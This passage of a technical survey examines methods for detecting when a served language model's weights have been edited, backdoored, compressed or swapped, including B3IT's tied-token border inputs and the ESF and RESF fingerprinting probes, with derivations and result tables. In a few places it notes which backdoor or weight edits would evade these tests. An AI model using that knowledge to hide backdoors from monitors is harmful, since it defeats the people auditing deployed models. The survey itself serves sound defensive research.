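Lowering the temperature therefore raises the factor $1/T^2$, but it also pushes the leading token's probability towards 1, which shrinks $p(1-p)$.

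### Ties at low temperature

At low temperature, the signal-to-noise ratio depends on whether the top tokens are tied. If one token leads by a margin $\Delta$, the probability of the others falls like $e^{-\Delta/T}$, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio goes to zero and small edits become undetectable. If two or more tokens are exactly tied for the lead, they keep equal probabilities at any low temperature, so the variance settles at a fixed value while $1/T^2$ grows without limit. Chauvin and colleagues call this difference in behavior a phase transition.

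The last column gives the number of requests a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, an edit that moves the gap between two tied tokens by 0.01. It assumes the tester knows that the original split was even.

| Temperature | Probability of the favoured token | Requests needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5025 | about 314,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | about 35 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 6 |

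A logit shift of 0.01 is realistic for an edit that barely changes the model's outputs. At a temperature of 1, it produces a KL divergence of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ on this prompt, close to the average of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ that Tanveer measured on ordinary prompts for the Phi-2 backdoor. The refusal edits by Arditi and colleagues had divergences of at least 0.014, which on a two-token tie corresponds to a shift of about a third of a logit. If tied prompts respond to an edit about as strongly as ordinary ones do, border inputs should reveal refusal edits like these very easily.

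### Edits that move tied tokens together

The theorem has a condition: the edit must move the tied logits by different amounts. Chauvin and colleagues prove that this holds for almost every direction. The directions that violate it form a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full space of weights, as long as a certain matrix is not zero. The matrix can't be zero, because the sum of its diagonal entries is at least

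$$(\|h\|^2 + 1)\Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations entering the last layer and $k$ is the number of tied tokens. A direction drawn at random therefore satisfies the condition with probability one.

As with SSF, the weakness is that real edits are not drawn at random. Suppose an attacker changes only the last-layer weights that belong to a single token, as in the earlier two-weight example. On a prompt where two other tokens are tied, neither of their logits changes, so the tie remains unless the edited token's logit overtakes both. Such an edit has probability zero under a random draw, but it is an obvious choice for an attacker. The condition should rarely fail for fine-tuning, which changes most of the weights.

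Edits that barely move the gap are probably a bigger problem than edits that don't move it at all. An edit that moves the gap by 0.0001 satisfies the condition, but the tester would need a temperature 100 times lower to get the same signal as from a shift of 0.01. B3IT reduces the risk of missing such an edit by using five border inputs, which will usually have different tied tokens.

### The best temperature for a near tie

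Exact ties are the ideal case. Suppose instead that the leader is ahead by a small gap $g$. Write $u = g/T$, so that the leader's probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Replacing $T$ by $g/u$ in the two-token formula gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{d^2}{g^2}\,u^2\,p(1-p)$$

Only $u^2 p(1-p)$ depends on the temperature. Its logarithm has the derivative $2/u + 1 - 2p$, and $2p - 1$ equals $\tanh(u/2)$, so the maximum is where

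$$u \tanh(u/2) = 2$$

The solution is $u \approx 2.4$, so the signal peaks at a temperature of about $g/2.4$ and weakens at higher and lower temperatures. This table shows the effect for a gap of 0.1 and an edit that narrows the gap by 0.01.

| Temperature | Probability of the leader before the edit | Requests needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.5% | about 315,000 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | about 3,900 |
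| 0.042 | 91.7% | about 1,550 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | about 3,300 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | about 84,000 |

A black-box tester can't see the gap between the top two logits, but can still find the best temperature by adjusting it until the runner-up token appears in about one reply in 12. That rate marks the best temperature whatever the gap is.

At the peak, $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is about $0.44\,d^2/g^2$, so halving the gap cuts the number of requests needed to a quarter. The best prompts have a small gap relative to how fast the edit moves it, the same margin-to-gradient ratio used for image classifiers. If the edit favours the runner-up by more than the gap, the top token changes, and a single reply at temperature zero shows it.

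### Temperature zero and numerical noise

Services often don't offer the lowest temperatures. In vLLM, open-source software for running language models, a temperature of exactly zero makes the server always take the token with the highest logit, which is called *greedy* decoding. vLLM raises any setting between 0 and 0.01 to 0.01. It still did this in July 2026, according to OSV's *vLLM* (2026), a security notice about values that slip past the check. A customer of such a server can't use the temperature of 0.001 in the first table, and must choose between 0.01 and greedy decoding.

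Chauvin and colleagues found many apparent ties, although exact ties should be extremely rare because logits are in principle real numbers. They attribute the apparent ties to limited numerical precision and to noise in the serving systems. If a server's arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, greedy decoding would return the same token every time, even at a tie, so sampling at temperature zero would never reveal a border input.

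Rounding alone can create a tie. The bfloat16 format keeps seven binary digits after the leading one, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Two logits that differ by 0.05 may therefore round to the same value. Rounding can also hide an edit to the weights. If the edit raises one logit by 0.01, the rounded value changes only about 8% of the time.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models greedily on 12 hardware set-ups that differed in the type and number of processors and in batch size. In one example, the two most likely next words were "know" and "have". One run gave them probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%, and another gave 46.64% and 46.65%, so the two runs continued with different words. The logit gap is ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125, or one bfloat16 step, in the first run and almost zero in the second, so a single rounding step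 probably caused the divergence. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation between set-ups almost disappeared.

According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, identical requests can get different replies because the server processes them in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because the hardware rounds after each addition, a different order gives a slightly different sum. Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and eight as "New York City".

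At temperature zero, this noise randomizes the output much as sampling does at higher temperatures. If it shifts the gap between two tied tokens by a random amount on each request, with a standard deviation of 0.1, greedy replies split evenly between the two tokens. An edit that moves the gap by 0.01 changes the split to 54–46, which takes about 1,240 requests to detect. The noise acts like a temperature that the tester can't lower, so the test can't reach the theorem's unlimited sensitivity on a noisy server.

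Removing the noise causes a different problem. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical. If a provider made the same improvement, every border input would return one fixed answer under greedy decoding, which would look to a tester just like the effect of a small weight edit. A low but nonzero temperature is safer in that case, because the server then draws tokens at random and the near tie still shows in the replies.

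The serving system can still influence the output. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across processors, batch sizes and models, and found that numerical noise can significantly change the generated text at temperatures above zero. A bug in how a server handles precision can also change the top token. At Anthropic, some operations compared probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Such a mismatch is most likely when two tokens are nearly tied.

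In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin counted the requests needed to find a border input on 93 endpoints at a range of temperatures. The results approached a limit as the temperature fell, but those at exactly zero were clearly different from it. Chauvin has no firm explanation beyond special handling of zero. vLLM's rule would produce this pattern on servers that use it, because it treats every nonzero setting below 0.01 as 0.01 and switches to greedy decoding at zero. This probably explains part of the jump, if the lowest settings in the experiment were below 0.01.

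### Finding border inputs

B3IT sends many random prompts, each a single token to keep the cost down. It sends each prompt three times at the lowest temperature available and keeps those whose first output token varies. To find strings that most models read as one token, Chauvin and colleagues searched the vocabularies of 11 tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens), which together cover 47 models.

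If each border input splits evenly between its two tokens, sending each prompt up to three times finds a border input in the fewest requests on average, unless more than 75% of prompts are border inputs. Let $f$ be the share of prompts that are border inputs. Two requests reveal a border input half of the time, so finding one takes $4/f$ requests on average. Three requests reveal it 75% of the time, and the tester can stop early if the first two replies differ, so the average is $4/f - 2/3$. If one prompt in 100 is a border input, the averages are 400 and 399.3 requests, so the choice between two and three hardly matters. Sending each prompt up to four times would take about 14% more requests.

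The search is likely to miss prompts with very uneven splits. If a prompt's first token split 992 to 8, as in the Feynman example, three requests would reveal the split only 2.4% of the time. Missing such prompts does little harm, because the search favours prompts with nearly even splits, and those are the most sensitive.

### Testing for a change

After the search, the tester samples the model 50 times on each border input to record its usual replies. To check for a change later, the tester samples the same inputs again and compares the two sets of replies. In the theoretical version of the test, the tester reports a change if either set contains a token that is missing from the other. This relies on an edit usually breaking the tie, so that the model returns only one of the tied tokens.

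If two tokens split evenly, $n$ replies all show the same token with probability $2^{-(n-1)}$, even if nothing has changed. With three replies per input, this false alarm occurs 25% of the time on each border input and 76% of the time on at least one of five. Ten replies per input lower the 76% to about 1%. No test can do much better, because Chauvin and colleagues prove that the false-alarm and miss rates must sum to at least $2^{-(n+1)}$ if the tester samples $n$ replies each time.

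For routine monitoring, B3IT uses only three new replies per prompt, too few for the strict rule to work. It instead measures the *total variation distance* between the old and new replies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares, and averages it over the five prompts. With three replies, a prompt whose two tokens are still evenly split gives about 0.25 on average. A prompt that has settled on one of its two tokens gives 0.5, and one that now produces entirely new tokens gives 1. This version performed nearly as well as log-probability tracking on a benchmark of small edits.

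### Live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs at temperature zero on 131 OpenRouter endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. They left out free endpoints, kept the two cheapest for each model and each provider, and dropped any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the sample leans towards cheap models.

| Prompts tried per endpoint | At least one border input | At least five |
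| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 95 endpoints (73%) | 86 (66%) |
| 2,000 | 99 (76%) | 90 (69%) |
| 2,000, including models that can't skip their reasoning | 102 (78%) | 91 (69%) |

For models that write out reasoning before they answer, the first word of the reasoning served as the output. This failed on two endpoints because they hid the reasoning. On most endpoints, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests.

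Whether a prompt is a border input depends on the server as well as the weights. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model were 2.4 times as high as for other prompts. Between different models, the ratio was 1.07. Chauvin and colleagues reasonably take the 1.07 as a sign that border inputs are sensitive to the weights. But 2.4 is surprisingly low if the weights are the same. If 2% of prompts were border inputs, it would mean that only about 5% of one provider's border inputs were also border inputs on another's endpoint.

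DeepSeek's own endpoint for DeepSeek-V3.2 yielded no border inputs in 6,000 requests, while some other providers' endpoints for the same model yielded dozens. An owner who searches for border inputs on a private copy might therefore find that few of them work on the public service. Searching on the service itself avoids this problem.

The monitoring experiment came earlier and used a different set of endpoints. Of 93 candidates, 53 had at least one border input, and Chauvin and colleagues tested these once a day for 23 days. They found eight changes, counting a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four.

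Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other providers. A few days before the Mistral switch, Together AI had announced that it was redirecting requests for that DeepSeek model to a newer version, so the other providers may have done the same. Nobody has explained the other five changes.

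The only confirmed case is thus a replacement of the whole model, which almost any test would catch. The counting rule could also easily miss the small edits the method is designed to detect, because a model that always outputs the same token from each evenly tied pair produces an average distance of about 0.5, right on the threshold.

Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues found a rate of 0.86. The endpoints, thresholds and periods all differed, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is more sensitive.

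### Keeping the test running

The search cost less than half a cent per endpoint, and hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. But a border input stops being useful once the model changes, so the tester has to search again after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) presents a monitoring system that avoids this by using one fixed set of ordinary-language prompts for every endpoint. The extra searches are a minor expense at B3IT's prices. The bigger drawback is that after each search, later checks compare against the changed model instead of the original.

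Resellers that pass requests on to other companies' servers are a harder case. *KBF* (2026), which tests whether such services provide the model they advertise, argues that resellers change their back ends and settings too often for a tester to collect a stable history. Its experiments therefore exclude methods that compare an endpoint with its own past.

Providers can also make the test more expensive, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. B3IT needs only one token, so a customer under that rule would pay for 15 unused tokens.

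## Optimised token sequences for language models

B3IT finds its prompts by trial and error, because a customer without the weights can't compute gradients. An owner with a reference model can search for a sensitive prompt directly, as SSF does for images. Two 2025 papers from the group behind IBSF do this for language models. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues) searches for prompts that produce large activations just before the last layer. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues) searches for prompts on which the model's uncertainty about the next token changes quickly when the weights change. Both methods need only text replies to run the prompts, but they need the weights to design them. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this limits ESF to models whose weights the tester has.

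### From pixels to tokens

SSF can follow the gradient in small steps because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, but tokens are discrete, so a prompt can't be adjusted this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and replacing a single token in one of them gives a million alternatives. A language model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a program can adjust smoothly. But the adjusted embeddings rarely match any real token, so the program has to replace them with nearby ones that do, and may lose part of what it gained. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which identifies models from their replies, has the same problem and swaps words for others of similar meaning as a substitute for small changes to the input.

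Unlike an intact image classifier, which almost always returns the same label for the same input, an intact language model can return a different token on every request. Hu and colleagues adapted SSF and PublicCheck to a language model by treating the most probable token as the label. With a single probe, the adapted methods detected only 11% to 15% of backdoored copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and Hu and colleagues report that both methods also often flagged intact models.

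Finally, language models have far more weights. SSF has to differentiate a gradient, which takes a lot of time and memory when the gradient has billions of entries. When Bai and colleagues optimised the gradient over all the layers of LLaMA-3-8B, one probe took 17 minutes and 105 GB of memory on two data-centre processors.

### Why ESF only needs the activations

ESF stands for Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting. The efficiency comes from the last layer, which is linear. Let $h$ be the list of activations entering it, $W$ its weights, $z$ the logits coming out and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. As in the earlier last-layer example, the gradient of a token's logit with respect to that token's row of weights is $h$, and the other rows don't affect it. Squaring the entries and adding them up over all the tokens gives

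$$\Big\|\frac{\partial z}{\partial W}\Big\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{V}\sum_j h_j^2 = V\,\|h\|^2$$

Since $V$ is fixed, the prompt with the largest gradient in the last layer is the one whose activation vector $h$ has the largest norm. The model already computes $h$ when it answers, so the search has to differentiate only once. ESF measures the sensitivity of logits, so its formula for the last layer is SSF's without the factor that depends on the probabilities. That factor favoured undecided inputs in SSF, so without it ESF's objective has no preference for prompts with narrow margins.

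An edit can also be in any other layer. Bai and colleagues argue that raising one layer's sensitivity raises that of all the others, and prove that the ratio between two layers' sensitivities always lies between two constants. But the gap between the constants grows exponentially with the distance between the layers. If each layer can amplify a signal at most twice as much as it does at least, the constants for layers 20 apart differ by a factor of about a million. The proof then doesn't rule out a large fall in an early layer's sensitivity when the last layer's doubles. It also doesn't cover attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens.

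Better evidence comes from an experiment that maximised the last layer's gradient on Qwen-2.5-0.5B for 1,000 steps. The gradients of the last two layers, the last three layers and the whole network followed the same trend.

### The effect of normalisation

The derivation assumes that a prompt can make $h$ longer. Modern language models restrict this, because they rescale the activations just before the last layer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use a method called RMSNorm. These are the three model families in ESF's tests. RMSNorm divides a list $x$ of $d$ activations by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, its *gain* $\gamma_j$:

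$$h_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \|h\|^2 = d\,\sum_j \gamma_j^2\,u_j^2$$

Here $u$ is $x$ scaled to a length of one, so it records only the direction of $x$. Without the gains, the result always has length $\sqrt{d}$. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use this fact to recognise which model produced a set of probabilities. If all the gains were equal, every prompt would give an $h$ of the same length, so a search for a longer one could not succeed. In the earlier example of two images with activations (2, 0) and (10, 0), the second was five times as sensitive to the last layer's weights. With normalisation and gains of 1, both would become (1.41, 0).

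In real models the gains differ, so the length of $h$ depends on its direction. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports lengths after normalisation of around 140 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 for Qwen-2.5-7B. A Qwen prompt at the top of that range needs an edit only about 9% smaller than one at the bottom to shift the logits by the same amount, whereas the margin can differ between prompts by a factor of 100 or more. An optimised prompt may produce an $h$ whose length is outside the ordinary range, but that length can never exceed $\sqrt{d}$ times the largest gain.

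Bai and colleagues plot an activation length that rises from about 1,800 to 2,500 during the search on Qwen-2.5-0.5B. That is more than five times the length measured in the larger Qwen model, so they may have taken it before normalisation. The activation length grows by a factor of at most 1.4, and under the derivation the gradient should grow by the same factor, but the plotted gradient rises from near zero to about 80,000. The plot confirms that the two rise together, but not that they are proportional.

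If the search does lengthen $x$ rather than $h$, it could even make edits harder to detect. An edit to an earlier layer adds some change $\delta$ to $x$, and after normalisation only the change in direction matters, which is roughly $\|\delta\|/\|x\|$. A longer $x$ reduces this ratio unless $\delta$ grows as well. ESF still detects edits well, so something else must help. A plausible cause is that the search ends at strings no user would type, where neither training nor the attacker is likely to have constrained the model's answers. GRID's random static has the same advantage for image classifiers.

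The full gradient works a little better than the ESF shortcut. For backdoors in the last three layers, a single full-gradient probe detected 62.2% of the edits to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, against 47.6% for ESF. On the four other models, the full gradient was ahead by 2.2 to 9.4 points. With five probes, the full gradient detected 100% of the edits on every model, and ESF detected at least 99.6%.

### A recorded set of 50 tokens

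ESF allows for random replies by recording the tokens an intact model could plausibly return. Services usually stop a model from sampling very unlikely tokens. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and *nucleus sampling* (top-p) keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share. For each probe, Bai and colleagues store the reference model's 50 most probable first tokens. If the served model's first token is not among them, the tester concludes that someone has edited the model.

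A service that samples from the top 50 or fewer tokens can't produce a false alarm this way, unless numerical noise swaps tokens ranked around fiftieth. But the test misses most changes, because an edit can reverse the order of the leading tokens, or move most of the probability from one to another, and every reply will still be in the set. The test can detect an edit only if a token from outside the set rises into the sampled range.

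A single ESF probe is surprisingly weak against some large changes. It detected a swap from Qwen-2.5-0.5B to Qwen-2.5-7B, a model 14 times as large, 66.6% of the time. It detected swaps between model families at least 99.8% of the time. Related models apparently share many of their top 50 tokens even on strange prompts.

The test also depends on how the served model samples. This table covers backdoors in the last three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B and gives percentages.

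| Served model samples from | Detected, 1 probe | Detected, 5 probes | False alarms, 1 probe | False alarms, 5 probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| top 10 tokens, top 70% of probability | 98.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| top 20 tokens, top 80% | 90.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| top 50 tokens, top 92% | 59.8 | 98.4 | 0 | 0 |
| top 100 tokens, top 95% | 47.8 | 96.8 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

Detection improves as the served model samples from fewer tokens, which is odd because a model restricted to its ten most likely tokens should be less likely to produce one outside a fixed set of 50. The high detection rates in the first two rows would make sense if the recorded set had shrunk to match, but according to the paper it stayed at 50. The false-alarm rates don't fit the stated rule either. The tester flags a model if any probe flags it, so five independent probes, each with an 11.2% false-alarm rate, should raise a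 false alarm about 45% of the time, not the reported 2.8%.

### Choosing probes that lie far apart

For each model, Bai and colleagues generate 2,500 prompts and keep the 500 most sensitive. They then pick a small set from these using the Max Coverage Strategy, which starts with a random prompt and repeatedly adds the one whose activations $h$ are furthest from those of the nearest prompt already chosen. Counting active neurons, as VerIDeep does, would be of little use here, because normalisation doesn't set activations to exactly zero.

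Spreading the probes out makes it harder for an edit to be nearly perpendicular to all of them, but activations that are far apart can still lie on the same line through the origin. Suppose three probes have the activations (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 3). Starting from (3, 0), the strategy picks (−3, 0), which is 6 away, over (0, 3), which is 4.2 away. The edit (0, 0.2) from the earlier example then leaves the logit unchanged on both chosen probes, and only the third would have revealed it. Real activations may seldom point in opposite directions, though.

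Two probes chosen at random detected 61.6% of the backdoors in the last three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They would have detected 72.5% if their misses were independent, so randomly chosen probes tend to miss the same backdoors. Two probes chosen with the Max Coverage Strategy detected 88.2%, which suggests that each detects backdoors the other misses. Probes chosen later may also be more sensitive individually, since they lie at the edge of the pool.

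The theory behind the strategy is weaker than its results. Bai and colleagues try to prove that a batch of random probes almost certainly includes one with an unusually long activation vector, but the inequality they use limits how often such vectors occur, so it supports the opposite conclusion. The proof also assumes that normalisation gives all probes activation vectors of similar length, in which case searching for the longest would gain little. They also try to prove that an edit shifts the logits by at least the sensitivity multiplied by the size of the edit, but to first order that product is the maximum shift. As with SSF, high sensitivity guarantees a large shift only on average over random edits.

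### ESF's detection rates and cost

Bai and colleagues took five models and made ten edited copies of each model for each kind of edit. They fine-tuned with one pass through 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. For the backdoors, 500 of those examples contained a trigger. The compressed models stored their weights in 8 or 4 bits. The percentages are for a single probe and the first token of the reply. Both Qwen models are version 2.5, the smaller Llama is version 3.2 and the larger one is version 3.

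| Edit | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 95.2 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 100 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 69.4 | 56.2 | 65.6 | 80.0 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning, last 3 layers | 45.6 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 | 55.4 |
| Backdoor, all weights | 92.2 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 100 | 76.4 |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 75.0 | 80.2 | 66.0 | 86.6 | 62.8 |
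| Backdoor, last 3 layers | 47.6 | 65.6 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 65.0 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 81.2 | 73.0 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 55.6 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 63.2 | 43.4 | 66.2 | 53.6 | 49.6 |

With five probes, the detection rate was 100% for 34 of the 40 combinations, and the lowest was 99.2%, for Mistral-7B in 8 bits. For the backdoor in the last three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the rate rose from 47.6% to 99.6%. Backdoors were about as easy to detect as ordinary fine-tuning. But the training didn't penalise changes to other answers, as an attacker trying to stay hidden probably would, so this result is reassuring only for backdoors made this way.

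These rates imply very large changes in the model's token rankings on the probes. If the 50 allowed tokens were equally likely, a 47.6% detection rate would mean that about half of the edited model's top 50 tokens were new. ESF's performance on edits as light as those in Chauvin and colleagues' benchmark is unknown.

Checking more tokens of the reply also raises the detection rate. On the same Qwen backdoor, a single probe had a detection rate of 47.6% using one token, 58.2% using two and 62.4% using three. A later token on its own is slightly worse than the first, because it depends on the tokens before it and the recorded set has to allow for more possibilities. For a backdoor trained into all the weights, the rate fell from 92.2% with only the first token to 89.6% with only the third.

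ESF's shortcut reduced the time to make a probe by 71.5% and the memory by 37.3% compared with optimising the gradient of every layer, averaged over the five models. On LLaMA-3-8B, it took 299 seconds instead of 1,017 and used 66 GB instead of 105 GB. Generating all 2,500 candidates one at a time on the same hardware would still take almost nine days for LLaMA-3-8B, but less than 17 hours for Qwen-2.5-0.5B.

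### RESF's entropy gradient

RESF (Regularized Entropy-Sensitive Fingerprinting) starts from the divergence between the token probabilities before and after an edit. For a small edit $\Delta w$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top\, \mathcal{I}(x)\,\Delta w$$

The *Fisher information* $\mathcal{I}(x)$ is a table, with one row and one column for every weight, that measures how strongly the probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Because the edit is unknown, Hu and colleagues aim for a large *trace*, the sum of the table's diagonal entries. Like SSF, this assumes that the edit is equally likely to point in any direction.

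Computing the trace requires a gradient for every token in the vocabulary. RESF replaces it with the gradient of a single number, the entropy of the next token:

$$S(x) = \|\nabla_w H(x)\|, \qquad H(x) = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y$$

Hu and colleagues prove that the trace is at least $S(x)^2/(\log V)^2$, so a prompt with a large entropy gradient must have a fairly large trace. The search maximises

$$J(x) = S(x) - \lambda H(x)$$

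where the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on uncertain prompts. The reason for the penalty is that a model with high entropy returns many different tokens even if nobody has edited it, which makes false alarms more likely.

The lower bound doesn't work in reverse. A prompt can have a large trace and no entropy gradient at all, and border inputs are the clearest case. Suppose only two tokens have any real probability, with a logit gap of $g$ and a probability of $p$ for the leader at a temperature of 1. Then

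$$S(x) = g\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_w g\|$$

At an exact tie, $g$ is zero, so the entropy gradient is zero however strongly the weights affect the gap. Entropy is at its maximum there, so a small change in the gap in either direction hardly affects it. The table compares prompts whose gaps are equally sensitive to the weights. Its last column gives the factor that determines how much a tester learns from each reply at a temperature of 1.

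| Leader's probability | Logit gap | Entropy gradient | $p(1-p)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.249 |
| 82.4% | 1.54 | 0.224 | 0.145 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.198 | 0.090 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

The entropy gradient peaks where the most likely token has about 82% of the probability, and the penalty pushes the search towards prompts on which the model is even more certain. An exact tie between two tokens scores $-0.69\lambda$, which is worse than the zero scored by a prompt on which the model is completely certain, even though that prompt gives the tester no information. RESF therefore avoids the prompts that B3IT looks for.

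At a temperature of 1, the 82% prompt needs only about 1.7 times as many replies as the tied one. At a temperature of 0.1, the runner-up on the 82% prompt appears about once in five million replies. A tied prompt is 100 times as informative at a temperature of 0.1 as at 1.

### Making the prompt

Hu and colleagues start with 20 random tokens and adjust their embeddings freely for 500 steps, which gives a *soft prompt* that no user could type. Over another 200 steps, they convert it to real tokens with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which replaces one token at a time and keeps the replacements that best preserve the score.

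The search needs second derivatives because $S(x)$ is itself computed from a gradient. The paper's section on limitations acknowledges this, although its introduction says that the entropy gradient eliminates computationally intensive second-order operations. As with SDBF, standard software would mix the gradients of different prompts in a batch, so the program has to make the probes one at a time. A set of 100 takes about eight hours for a model with 7 billion weights on two H20 processors, or almost five minutes per probe. ESF took about two and a half minutes per probe for Qwen-2.5-7B on the same type of hardware.

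### Separating an edit from a temperature change

RESF is designed to tolerate a host running an intact model at a different temperature from the one the owner used to record the answers. The owner records the probabilities at a fairly high temperature, 0.7 in the tests, and keeps tokens with a probability above 1%. The tester then sends the same probe up to 100 times.

Changing the temperature raises every recorded probability to the same power $\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

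$$q_i(\beta) = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

If an intact model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at one temperature, halving the temperature makes $\beta = 2$ and changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature can produce 60%, 10% and 30%, because changing the temperature never changes which tokens are more likely than others. Two checks run during the 100 requests.

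- *Rule E* looks for a token outside the recorded list that turns up too early. If such tokens had a total probability of 0.1% in the reference model, and the allowed false-alarm rate is 1%, a single one in the first 11 replies raises the alarm.
- *Rule P* begins at the 30th reply. It finds the $\beta$ that best fits the counts so far and uses Pearson's chi-squared test to measure how far they still are from the prediction. Because the tester repeats the test after each reply, up to 71 times, each test gets 1/71 of the total false-alarm allowance of 5%.

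Rule E's guarantee fails when the recorded list leaves out a lot of probability. Rule E rounds up the number of replies to check, so it's always at least one. If tokens outside the list have a total probability of 5%, the first reply alone causes a false alarm 5% of the time, whatever limit the tester chose. The entropy penalty should make such probes uncommon.

Rule P can't detect some weight edits from prompts with only two likely tokens. If an edit changes the split from 80–20 to 90–10, a $\beta$ of 1.58 fits the new split perfectly, so the edit looks the same as a lower temperature. Rule P can detect a change to 70–30, because $\beta$ can't go below 1. With three or more recorded tokens, an edit goes undetected only if it scales all the gaps between their logits by the same factor. The entropy penalty favours prompts with few likely tokens, so it probably makes missed edits more common.

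### RESF's results

The tests used the same five model families and sizes as ESF's and similar kinds of edit, but with a newer version of Mistral-7B. The table shows the percentages for a single probe. The last row is the share of tests that flagged an unedited model.

| Edit | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B (v3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 78.8 | 80.3 | 87.7 | 81.8 | 75.3 |
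| Fine-tuning, last 3 layers | 59.1 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 50.4 | 70.4 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 37.9 | 37.1 | 64.1 | 39.5 | 32.0 |
| Backdoor, all weights | 89.4 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Backdoor, last 3 layers | 62.1 | 72.7 | 73.8 | 58.6 | 70.4 |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 42.3 | 35.8 | 55.0 | 34.9 | 42.1 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 86.4 | 80.3 | 83.8 | 62.1 | 66.6 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 45.5 | 72.7 | 82.3 | 37.9 | 61.7 |
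| No edit (false alarms) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With five probes, every detection rate was at least 96.4%, and the false-alarm rate fell to between 0.01% and 0.54%. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they combine the five results, and the figures are hard to reconcile with independent probes. For LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, detection rose from 37.9% with one probe to 98.8% with five. If the probes were independent, at least one of the five would raise the alarm 90.7% of the time, and no way of combining their yes-or-no results could do better. Counting any alarm as a detection would also raise the false-alarm rate. Pooling the replies to all five probes before testing could improve both rates, but the paper doesn't describe doing this.

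An *ablation*, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, supports combining the two terms of the objective. These are single-probe rates for backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, in percent:

| Objective | All weights | Last 3 layers | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy gradient only | 64.3 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Low entropy only | 42.9 | 35.2 | 16.1 |
| Both | 89.4 | 62.1 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary prompts, same test | 23.7 | 15.3 | 14.2 |

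Prompts chosen only for low entropy, not for sensitivity, beat ordinary prompts by 2 to 20 points. Part of RESF's advantage may therefore come from the sequential test, which can detect small changes more easily when an intact model's replies barely vary.

The probes recorded at a temperature of 0.7 also raised few false alarms when Hu and colleagues ran the intact Qwen model at different temperatures. The false alarm rate was 0.03% at 0.1, 1.53% at 0.7 and 2.12% at 1.0. Detection is less robust and drops at low temperatures, as the two-token formula would suggest. With five probes, the detection rate was above 84.73% at 0.1, compared with nearly 100% at 0.7.

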